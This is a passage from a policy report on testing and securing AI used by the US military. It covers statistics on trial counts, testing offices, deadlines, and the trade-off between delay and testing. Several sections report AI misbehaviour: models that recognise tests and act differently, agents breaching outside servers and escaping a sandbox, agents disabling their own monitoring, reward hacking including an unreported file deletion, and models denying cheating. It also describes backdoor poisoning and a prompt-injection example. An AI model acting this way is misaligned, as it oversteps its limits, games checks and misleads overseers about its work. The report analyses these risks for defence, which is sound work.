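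The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/300, or 1 percent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials per day if the model changes every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |

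If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need about 47,000 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a busy system. Kane and Chaudhry cite officials' goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. At that pace, there would be an error every ten hours on average.

Computers can run 30,000 prompts in a day, so computing time is rarely the constraint. Someone has to decide whether each answer was right, and at two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of one person's work. A second model can mark the answers instead, but it will miss some failures. If it misses one in five, the number of clean trials needed rises from 30,000 to 37,500.

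Producing many test cases is easier than producing independent ones. Suppose testers write 300 convoy situations and have software reword each one 100 times, for 30,000 prompts. A model that fails on one version of a situation will often fail on the others. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, a standard correction from survey sampling treats the 30,000 prompts as about 594 independent ones. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. The cases must also resemble the mission, since 30,000 desert patrol tests without a failure would not establish a failure rate for a city.

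### When evidence from the old model carries over

When a system gets a new model, earlier tests of the radio link, the warning screen and the officer's training still apply if those parts stay the same. So do tests of a narrow image detector that the developers have frozen. A replacement language model needs new evidence about its behaviour, because its developers cannot list everything that changed.

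Testers can save much of the marking by running both models on the same reports. The new model can fail in only two ways: on a case where the old one also failed, or on a case where the two disagree. Therefore:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

The convoy model's output is either a warning or no warning, so a computer can compare the results of the old and new models. If they disagree on 50 of 30,000 reports, people need to examine only those 50. The comparison still requires all 30,000 reports, and it depends on the old model having been tested well. It also works badly for long written answers, because two good summaries of the same battle may share few sentences.

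Testers have to know that the model has changed before they can retest it. NSPM-11's rule against unapproved changes by vendors helps with this. If the department writes the rule into its contracts, a vendor's notice of an update can also trigger a new round of tests.

### Safety cases, staged release and monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Pentagon's version, the assurance case, is an argument that a system is trustworthy in a specific range of operations. Such an argument can combine tests of the model with evidence about the checks around it, so the model does not have to be nearly perfect.

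For example, the transport unit could add a simple filter that flags any report containing both a word such as "mine" and a location on the route. If the model misses 1 dangerous report in 100, and the filter misses 1 in 100 of those, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. Showing each rate separately takes 300 clean trials, so the total appears to fall from 30,000 to 600. (The combined confidence is also lower, at about 90 percent.)

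That saving depends on the filter catching the reports that the model misses, which may be vaguely worded ones that the filter would miss too. Testing this on 300 real misses from a model that misses 1 in 100 would take about 30,000 dangerous reports, which removes the saving. Testers therefore have to write difficult reports themselves and argue that these resemble real misses. Reviewers of a safety case should examine that argument first.

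Staged release provides more realistic evidence. The unit could first run the model on live reports without showing anyone its warnings, while officers work as before. The model's failures would harm nobody at this stage, and testers could compare its output with what happened on the road. A few convoys could then use the model before the whole force does. At 1,000 live reports a day, the first stage would cover 30,000 in a month, although reports where there was no danger can't show whether the model misses dangers.

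The testing manual requires programme managers to detect, track and respond to changes in performance after release. But as Courtney points out, the January strategy's monthly reports concentrate on new capabilities. A fielded model could therefore get worse without the reports showing it. Monitoring also depends on someone later learning whether the model was right. If a convoy hits a mine, it is clear that the model failed to warn of it, but a strike on the wrong building may leave no one to report the mistake.

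In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the department's first AI chief suggests having specially qualified testers in ordinary units do some of this work at the front, because sending every update back to a central facility would take too long in a war. These testers would see real conditions, but they would also work for the commander who wants the update.

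Courtney would match the length of testing to the risk. Office chatbots would get a 72-hour automated check. If one service had already certified a model for logistics or intelligence analysis, the model would get a 15-day review before another service used it. Targeting and autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case. The first two kinds of review would fit within the department's 30-day limit for fielding new models, so testing would conflict with fast fielding mainly for systems that can kill people.

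### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it will in use, which research since 2025 has weakened. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If one of each were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline and 50 percent for guessing.

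In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took covert actions less often if it believed it was being tested and more often if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

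Neither team studied a military system, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. But the problem still seems to exist. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Test results are weaker evidence if a model can recognise even some of its tests. Suppose it recognises 80 percent of them and always behaves well in those. Then only 6,000 of 30,000 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour when it does not suspect a test, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. If it recognises every test, a clean record provides no evidence about its behaviour in the field. Military exercises may be especially easy to recognise, because staff label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders.

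Running the model silently on live data gives it fewer clues that it is being tested. Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test, though these methods are still imperfect. A limit outside the model, such as a rule that no convoy leaves until a drone has checked the road, works whether or not the model recognises tests.

### The offices that test

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) leads the Pentagon's independent check on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff. The authorised civilian positions that GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists by area add up to 89 before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own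 oversight* also gives 30 after the cut but 126 before it, so the two counts probably cover different groups of staff.

The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons, including the staff cuts. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but GAO concluded that it had limited the depth and breadth of oversight.

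New technology often enters service through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, the test office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts. This route lies outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation affected its testing, but the report was still missing in May. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has also not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

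Within the central AI office, a Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That month, officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI use cases. The services and agencies do most of the detailed work, but three people can hardly check how well they are testing.

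The division also lacks independence. Since August 2025 the central AI office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also tracks the main AI projects and sets up the waiver board. Officials in this position may still decide carefully, but an independent test office is more valuable when they are under pressure to show progress.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is taking on a larger role in testing AI. It plays a key part in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part. The programme's tests could spare each military service from repeating basic checks, but they cannot show whether a model suits a particular mission.

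### What Congress and the President have ordered

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the U.S. Congress told the department to set up a team to develop a standard way to assess AI models. Three neighbouring sections of the act cover security requirements, practice environments and far more advanced AI. The table lists their deadlines and the two testing projects in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the text of NSPM-11.

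| Requirement | Deadline | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Model-assessment team (Section 1533) | 1 June 2026 | Not set up by mid-August |
| Standard assessment framework (Section 1533) | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment of all major AI systems (Section 1533) | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |
| Status update on the AI security framework (Section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | Goes to congressional committees |
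| Task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated systems for trying out AI (Section 1534) | 1 April 2026 | No sandbox by mid-August |
| Steering committee on advanced AI (Section 1535) | 1 April 2026 | No public sign of it by 30 June |
| Standard TEVV methods (NSPM-11) | 3 October 2026 | No public version by early December |
| Plan for computing that should include an AI test range (NSPM-11) | 3 September 2026 | No public version by early December |

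Section 1533 requires performance standards, test procedures and stricter assessment for riskier uses, but leaves the department to decide what counts as a pass. It covers only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year. That includes GenAI.mil but excludes a planning tool used by 40 staff officers, even if a bad answer from it could start a battle. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA*, their commentary on the act, that some of the most powerful systems may have few users and so escape assessment.

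The schedule is another weakness. If a vendor releases a model every two months, it will release about eight between the January 2026 strategy and the framework's June 2027 deadline. Congress could have asked for a short interim standard, such as a minimum number of mission-specific trials, while the team worked on the full version.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to prioritize research on reliable and controllable AI, but the test range depends on funding from Congress. Kane and Chaudhry also object that the memorandum names no office to oversee assurance as a whole. It does put the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence in charge of the test methods, so what is missing is an office with enough staff to apply them.

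### The claim that delay is the greater risk

In the Department of War memorandum setting out his strategy, Hegseth gives a reason the department might accept weaker evidence: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. Elsewhere the memorandum uses "aligns" for policies that match one another, so he could conceivably mean coordination between offices. Even in its usual AI sense, alignment would not cover an out-of-date target database or a stolen password, which can cause just as much harm.

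The claim is easier to examine as a comparison. Let *D* be the cost of delay, *L* the loss if the system fails, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chances of failure without and with further testing. Fielding the system now is the better choice if:

*D* > (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

Suppose delaying use would do 6 units of harm, and testing would lower the chance of failure from 5 percent to 1 percent. Testing is worth the delay if a failure would do more than 6 ÷ 0.04 = 150 units of harm. If a failure would do 50 units of harm, testing prevents an expected 2 units, which is less than the harm from waiting. At 1,000 units, testing prevents an expected 40, so the department should wait.

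Whether Hegseth's claim is true therefore depends on the system. It is probably true of a tool that drafts travel memos, since its mistakes do little harm. A targeting system's mistakes may kill a school full of children or lead to a wider war, so someone has to show that delay would do even more harm. Congress came closer to a proper comparison in Section 1513, where it directed the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks.

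### How well the premises hold up

The value of *D* depends partly on what rivals are doing. NSPM-11 asserts that they use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no examples. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese procurement records, patents and research papers showed strong military interest in AI, including DeepSeek's models. One university team said its system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Such records show that China is trying to adopt AI, but not how much of it works in combat units. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick found dozens of journal articles in which Chinese specialists worried about poor data and untrustworthy AI.

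Less testing can shorten a delay only if testing contributes to it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists testing requirements as one of eight bottlenecks, alongside technical problems, cultural inertia and industrial limits. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, although its board could already waive testing rules. They also cite a mid-2026 survey in which no decision-maker reported getting a security authorisation in under six months. Faster authorisations could therefore save months without cutting any tests of whether the model does its job.

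Testing is more valuable when units share a model, because they can all fail together. Suppose each of 100 units has a 5 percent chance of failure, which testing would cut to 1 percent. If the units use different models, about five will fail without testing, their neighbours can help, and each failure causes a loss of 1. Testing reduces the expected loss from 5 to 1, which doesn't justify a delay that causes a loss of 6. If all 100 use the same model, each still has a 5 percent chance of failure, but they fail together, no neighbours can help, and the total loss is 1,000. Testing then reduces the expected loss from 50 to 10, and that reduction of 40 justifies the same delay.

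Fielding AI early may also lead rivals to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can skip safety work to finish an AI system first. The danger increased with hostility between the teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they knew about each other's progress. The model covers a race to invent AI rather than to field it, but the incentive is similar. If China responds to an early American system by cutting its own tests, the United States loses part of its lead and faces an opponent with less reliable systems.

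The table shows how such changes affect the original example.

| Assumption | Cost of delay | Fall in chance of failure | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 4 points | 150 |
| Testing finds few of the faults | 6 | 1 point | 600 |
| Rivals quickly match the early system | 2 | 4 points | 50 |
| A limited release during testing provides half the benefit | 3 | 4 points | 75 |

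The second row supports Hegseth's position, because a poor test is not worth waiting for. The last row shows how staged release weakens the case for fielding everything at once.

### What each side can answer

Supporters of speed can reply that current methods also fail. If tired officers miss 8 percent of dangerous reports and an untested model would miss 5 percent, every week of testing leaves convoys with the worse protection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* adds that the department is losing staff and could end up with too few people to work the old way and no AI to help them. Some faults can also be found only in use, because soldiers discover problems that laboratory testers would not think to look for.

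The reply is strongest where AI replaces a procedure that has been measured and found mediocre, and where people can correct the AI's mistakes. It is weaker when nobody knows the model's failure rate. The department can't know the 5 percent figure in the example, or that the model beats the officers, until it has tested the model. A first trial can be short, since 60 cases without an error are enough to put the rate below 5 percent.

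Defenders of testing can also argue that it speeds adoption. Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to bypass a system whose failures nobody has mapped, so a rushed release can slow real adoption even as installations increase. War on the Rocks rejects the choice between gradual adoption and complete redesign as too binary, and most decisions about testing are not all-or-nothing either. A commander can field a document tool today, run a targeting model on live data without acting on its output, and keep both on a set schedule.

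Supporters of faster fielding have a stronger argument about rare disasters, because tests often cannot establish the risk in time. The probabilities in the break-even example cover a whole deployment, whereas the 3/*n* rule covers a single use. If a unit will use a system 1,000 times, keeping the chance of any failure below 1 percent requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per use, and showing that takes 300,000 trials without a failure. No Pentagon office could collect and mark that many realistic cases within 30 days. Fielding the system anyway does not reduce the risk. For high-volume lethal uses, the department would do better to limit the harm a failure can cause, by restricting the area, the number of strikes or the actions the software can take before a person with separate evidence checks them.

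## Attack, unintended behaviour and shared dependence

Tests show how a model handles the inputs its testers chose. Once the model is deployed, an adversary may choose some of its inputs, it may complete a task in a way nobody authorised, and many other systems may rely on it. All three problems grow with integration. For example, a malicious document can make a chatbot mislead its user, but an agent that can also send email and place orders may act on the document before anyone has read it.

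### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

In data poisoning, an attacker puts false or specially written material where developers will collect it for training. This may cause a general weakness, such as a detector that mistakes one type of missile launcher for a farm vehicle. It may also create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or marking appears. Ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

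In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained language models of several sizes and found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in any of them, although the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for a model trained on much of the internet. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and more complicated behaviour may be harder to plant. Even the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model.

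An attacker can also poison the data that a model consults after training. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an intruder breached an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available intelligence. It is not clear what information the intruder compromised. If someone altered records in such a system, every model that searched it could repeat the false information, even if the models themselves were working correctly.

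Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the documents a language model reads. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the documents as text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Suppose an AI purchasing agent compares quotations from five suppliers, and one quotation contains an instruction in white text to forward the other four prices. The network's access controls would not block the email, because the agent has a valid login and permission to send email.

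The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its tests of AI models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark for this attack. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacks succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3 percent of cases, apparently with up to 15 attempts per case. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 17 percent.

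Even a very low attack success rate gives limited protection against a patient attacker. In a separate Gray Swan competition in November, participants broke the safeguards of the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3 percent of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An office that accepts email from the public can easily receive 1,000 messages, so it also has to limit what a successful attack could do.

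### Stolen weights and compromised suppliers

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, retrain it to remove its refusals, and test attacks on it as often as they like before trying one on the original. If an agency trained the model on secret documents, the copy might also reveal some of their contents.

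There is little public evidence on how often attempts to steal model weights succeed. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 methods thieves could use, from bribing staff to breaking into data centres, but the list does not show how often they work. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used only ordinary paid queries to recover one layer from each of two older OpenAI models, for less than $20 per model. One layer is far less than a working copy, and providers have since restricted the features that made the attack possible.

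A supplier attack reaches its target through a company the target already trusts. An AI system may rely on a model developer, a cloud provider, a data-labelling firm and hundreds of free software packages, and an attacker needs to compromise only the least secure of them. AI coding tools have added another route because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who notices can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it.

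*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7 percent of those that open models recommended did not exist. Newer models probably invent fewer. The study measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, but it supports the Department of Defense's rule that programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified.

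### Agents that went beyond their task

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 with no attacker involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server of a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read parts of the program files and settings, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

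| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |

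The office of the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

In July, a group of OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with a benchmark. To get the solution, the models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software that OpenAI was running, and then entered Hugging Face's systems. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

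OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the hacking test, and the Medicare agent also lacked the protections of public models. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a commercial agent would do this, but they are more useful as evidence about detection, because a model's safeguards do not determine how soon its owner reads the logs. OpenAI began publishing such cases in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). It rated two of the next four "critical", but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

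Other companies' models have done similar things. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. OpenAI has also reported that its agents weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

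Australia is a US ally, and OpenAI could resolve the matter by email and briefings. But if an agent on a US military network broke into a rival's government server while researching a logistics question, the rival would probably assume that a commander had ordered it. The department could truthfully deny this and not be believed, especially if it took 54 days to find out what its agent had done.

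### What cheating rates measure

Developers train many agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. An agent may learn to collect the reward through a loophole in the task, which NIST and AI researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan tested 20 models for it in 25 scenarios and published the share of runs in which each model cheated. Selected results from early December 2026 were:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
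|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. A military supply agent could make the same kind of mistake. If told to clear a backlog of orders, it might cancel the oldest ones, which would reduce the backlog but leave units without the parts they had ordered. A plant's maintenance agent, told to reduce open alarms, might raise the alarm thresholds.

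The results are useful for choosing between models and deciding how closely to supervise one. The scores for the three companies whose models are on GenAI.mil range from the best to the worst. However, the tracker does not test the military versions, which may have different instructions and tools. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

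The percentages do not predict how often an agent will cheat in real work. The scenarios offer a shortcut and most real orders do not, so a supply agent handling 500 orders a day may mishandle fewer than the four that a 0.8 percent rate implies. Long, unfamiliar tasks could also produce more cheating than the scenarios. Small differences in score mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Rates also depend on the choice of test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which uses different tasks and 13 mostly older models, found rates from 0 to 13.9 percent.

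Telling AI models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent legitimately. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own computers, which would be more dangerous on a military network.

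Supervisors cannot rely on an agent's own account alone to know what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Supervisors therefore need a log that the agent cannot edit, and someone has to compare it with the agent's report.

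### Why three models may amount to one opinion

People often respond to unreliable advice by consulting more advisers, but this helps less when the advisers' errors share a cause. Suppose a headquarters has three advisers, each wrong in 1 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in one case in a million. If their errors always have the same cause, all three will be wrong together in 1 percent of cases, the same error rate as with one adviser.

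Most real cases lie in between. Let *b* be the share of each adviser's errors that come from a cause affecting all three at once. Then:

chance that all three err ≈ 0.01*b* + (0.01 × (1 − *b*))³

| Share of errors with a common cause (*b*) | All three err together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

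If only a tenth of the errors have a common cause, all three advisers are about a thousand times more likely to fail together than if their errors were independent. Adding a fourth adviser with the same weakness would barely reduce the chance of joint failure, because the probability of a failure from the common cause does not depend on the number of advisers.

AI products bought from different companies can share a hidden fault if they run on the same model. A command might use one product to summarise intelligence, a second to rank targets and a third to check the plan. If the model misreads an abbreviation in field reports, all three outputs may contain the mistake, and an officer who sees them agree might reasonably feel reassured. Instructing the third product to be critical can help it catch careless errors, but it still has the same training, so it may misread the abbreviation too.

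Using different models is better than using one, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying from several vendors, as NSPM-11 requires, therefore protects better against an outage or a contract dispute than against a shared mistake.

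Models from different vendors also fail together if they all read the same outdated database, so a second model needs separate evidence too.

Sharing one model still has advantages. Testing one model takes a third as many trials as testing three, and a correction reaches every user at once. For drafting and searching, where people can correct mistakes, one well-tested model may be the better choice.

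### The November 2026 outages

In one week of November 2026, a string of failures showed how many organisations depend on a few computer systems. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe the main ones:

- On 11 November a failed server upgrade interrupted Microsoft's email, its Teams meeting software and its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft traced the problem to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.
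- On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- On 17 November an internal update disrupted Apple's services, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline.

Several large failures in one week can be a coincidence. The administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure.

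The NSA outage has an indirect connection with AI. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the fixes had caused some systems not to restart, including at the NSA. The agency said only that the network went down during scheduled maintenance. Both statements can be true, since installing fixes is a normal part of maintenance.

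The Microsoft case is the most relevant to shared dependence, although AI did not cause it. The defect was in the network for months before it did any visible harm, and an office that lost its email lost its AI assistant at the same time. A faulty update to a widely used model could spread in the same way, and might be harder to notice because the model could give slightly worse advice without going offline.

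### AI as a defence for networks

AI's clearest benefit for defenders is finding flaws before an attacker does. In the same month, a start-up called Calif used AI to help find a bug in Java, a programming language many large companies rely on. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix. In its notice about the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate said it expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders.

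The Department of Defense is short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). The department is making AI training mandatory for all its cybersecurity roles, and candidates may use AI in its practical hiring tests. AI software that sorts routine alerts could free staff for harder work, but an attacker might try to hide instructions in the material it reads.

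Attackers can use the same abilities. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a category of "cyber weapons". The computer scientist Justin Cappos told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Google has found attackers using language models to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes, so every unpatched machine is in more danger once a patch is public.

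This makes slow patching riskier, but hurried patching can also go wrong, as the NSA outage shows. Installing a patch in stages reduces both risks. Suppose a patch prevents one server in 50 from restarting. An agency that patches 100 of its 1,000 servers first has about an 87 percent chance of seeing the problem while the other 900 are still running. Working in stages might add a day. Industrial equipment can take much longer, because a plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

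Under NSPM-12, the White House memorandum on national security systems, officials can order this work on the government's most sensitive networks, but a private utility that receives the same warning can decide to wait.

### What the safeguards cost

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using overlapping defences, starting with low-risk uses, and adding permissions as confidence grows. The table lists safeguards for the main failures and the drawbacks of each safeguard.

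| Failure | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Records of where data came from, and a second source for important facts | Less usable data and slower collection |
| Hidden instructions | Least privilege: the agent gets only the permissions its task needs | Staff finish some tasks by hand |
| Stolen weights | Separate networks, with few people able to copy files between them | Local computers to maintain, and slower updates |
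| Compromised supplier | Checks on outside software, and a trial on an isolated machine | Delay, including for urgent corrections |
| An agent exceeds its task | Least privilege, blocked outside connections, and approval for irreversible actions | Reviewers' time |
| A shared model fails | Different models with different evidence, and a manual fallback | More contracts and tests, regular drills and spare staff |

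Least privilege is usually the best place to start, because it limits the damage whether the cause is an attacker or the agent itself. The purchasing agent in the earlier example could not have leaked prices if it had been able to read quotations but not send email. Approval takes more time. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes almost 17 hours. If only the 25 irreversible actions need approval, the reviews take 50 minutes, and the reviewer is more likely to stay alert.

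Separating networks is effective but can fail. OpenAI's models, for example, left their test environment through a flaw in other software. An alarm for unexpected outside connections would cost little more and could reveal such an escape within minutes.

Some safeguards reduce one risk but increase another. Keeping a model on a separate network protects its weights but delays the corrections that protect everything else on that network. Using three vendors reduces dependence on any one model but gives attackers three companies to target.

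Manual fallback is the last defence and the hardest to reconcile with the reasons for adopting AI. A ten-person team that practises without its software for one day every quarter gives up 40 working days a year. It also needs a manual procedure to practise, but under the January 2026 AI strategy, staff must rebuild their procedures around AI. The Army's exercises suggested that 20 people with Maven could do the targeting work of more than 2,000. If the Army reduced its staff to match and Maven then failed in a war, the 20 could not do that work by hand, and the rest would have moved to other jobs.

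## Who controls a model after the government has bought it

A unit that can no longer do its work without AI depends on whoever can restrict, change or withdraw that AI. The maker of an army truck has little say over where soldiers drive it, but the developer of a language model can keep more influence after a sale through the contract, the model's training or the developer's access to the running system.

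| Kind of control | Example | What the government can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The buyer promises not to use the model for mass surveillance | Require a contract that allows any lawful use |
| Trained behaviour | The model refuses to help with chemical weapons | Test for refusals, or order a version trained differently |
| Technical access | The developer replaces the model overnight or switches it off | Ban vendors from holding this power |

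Each kind of control can exist without the others. Terms of use do not change the model, so it still answers an officer who breaks them, and the developer may never find out. A model trained to refuse a request still refuses it on a disconnected computer, even if the contract permits the request. Technical access depends on where the model runs. The developer can change a model at any time if it serves the model from its own cloud, but it usually cannot reach a copy it has delivered to a closed military network.

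### What the two federal rules cover

A vendor that accepts the "any lawful use" clause in Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy can no longer treat a lawful use as a breach of contract. The clause leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice the department's lawyers decide first, and a vendor that cannot see a classified operation would struggle to challenge their decision.

The White House wrote NSPM-11's rule against vendors disabling systems to cover a company's technical *capability* to disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor may therefore have to remove a remote off switch, because promising never to use it may not be enough.

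The wording is ambiguous. If the approval condition applies only to modifications, a vendor is not allowed to keep an off switch. If it applies to the whole list, a vendor can keep one that works only with the government's consent. The second reading is more practical because it lets an agency ask the vendor for help in an emergency.

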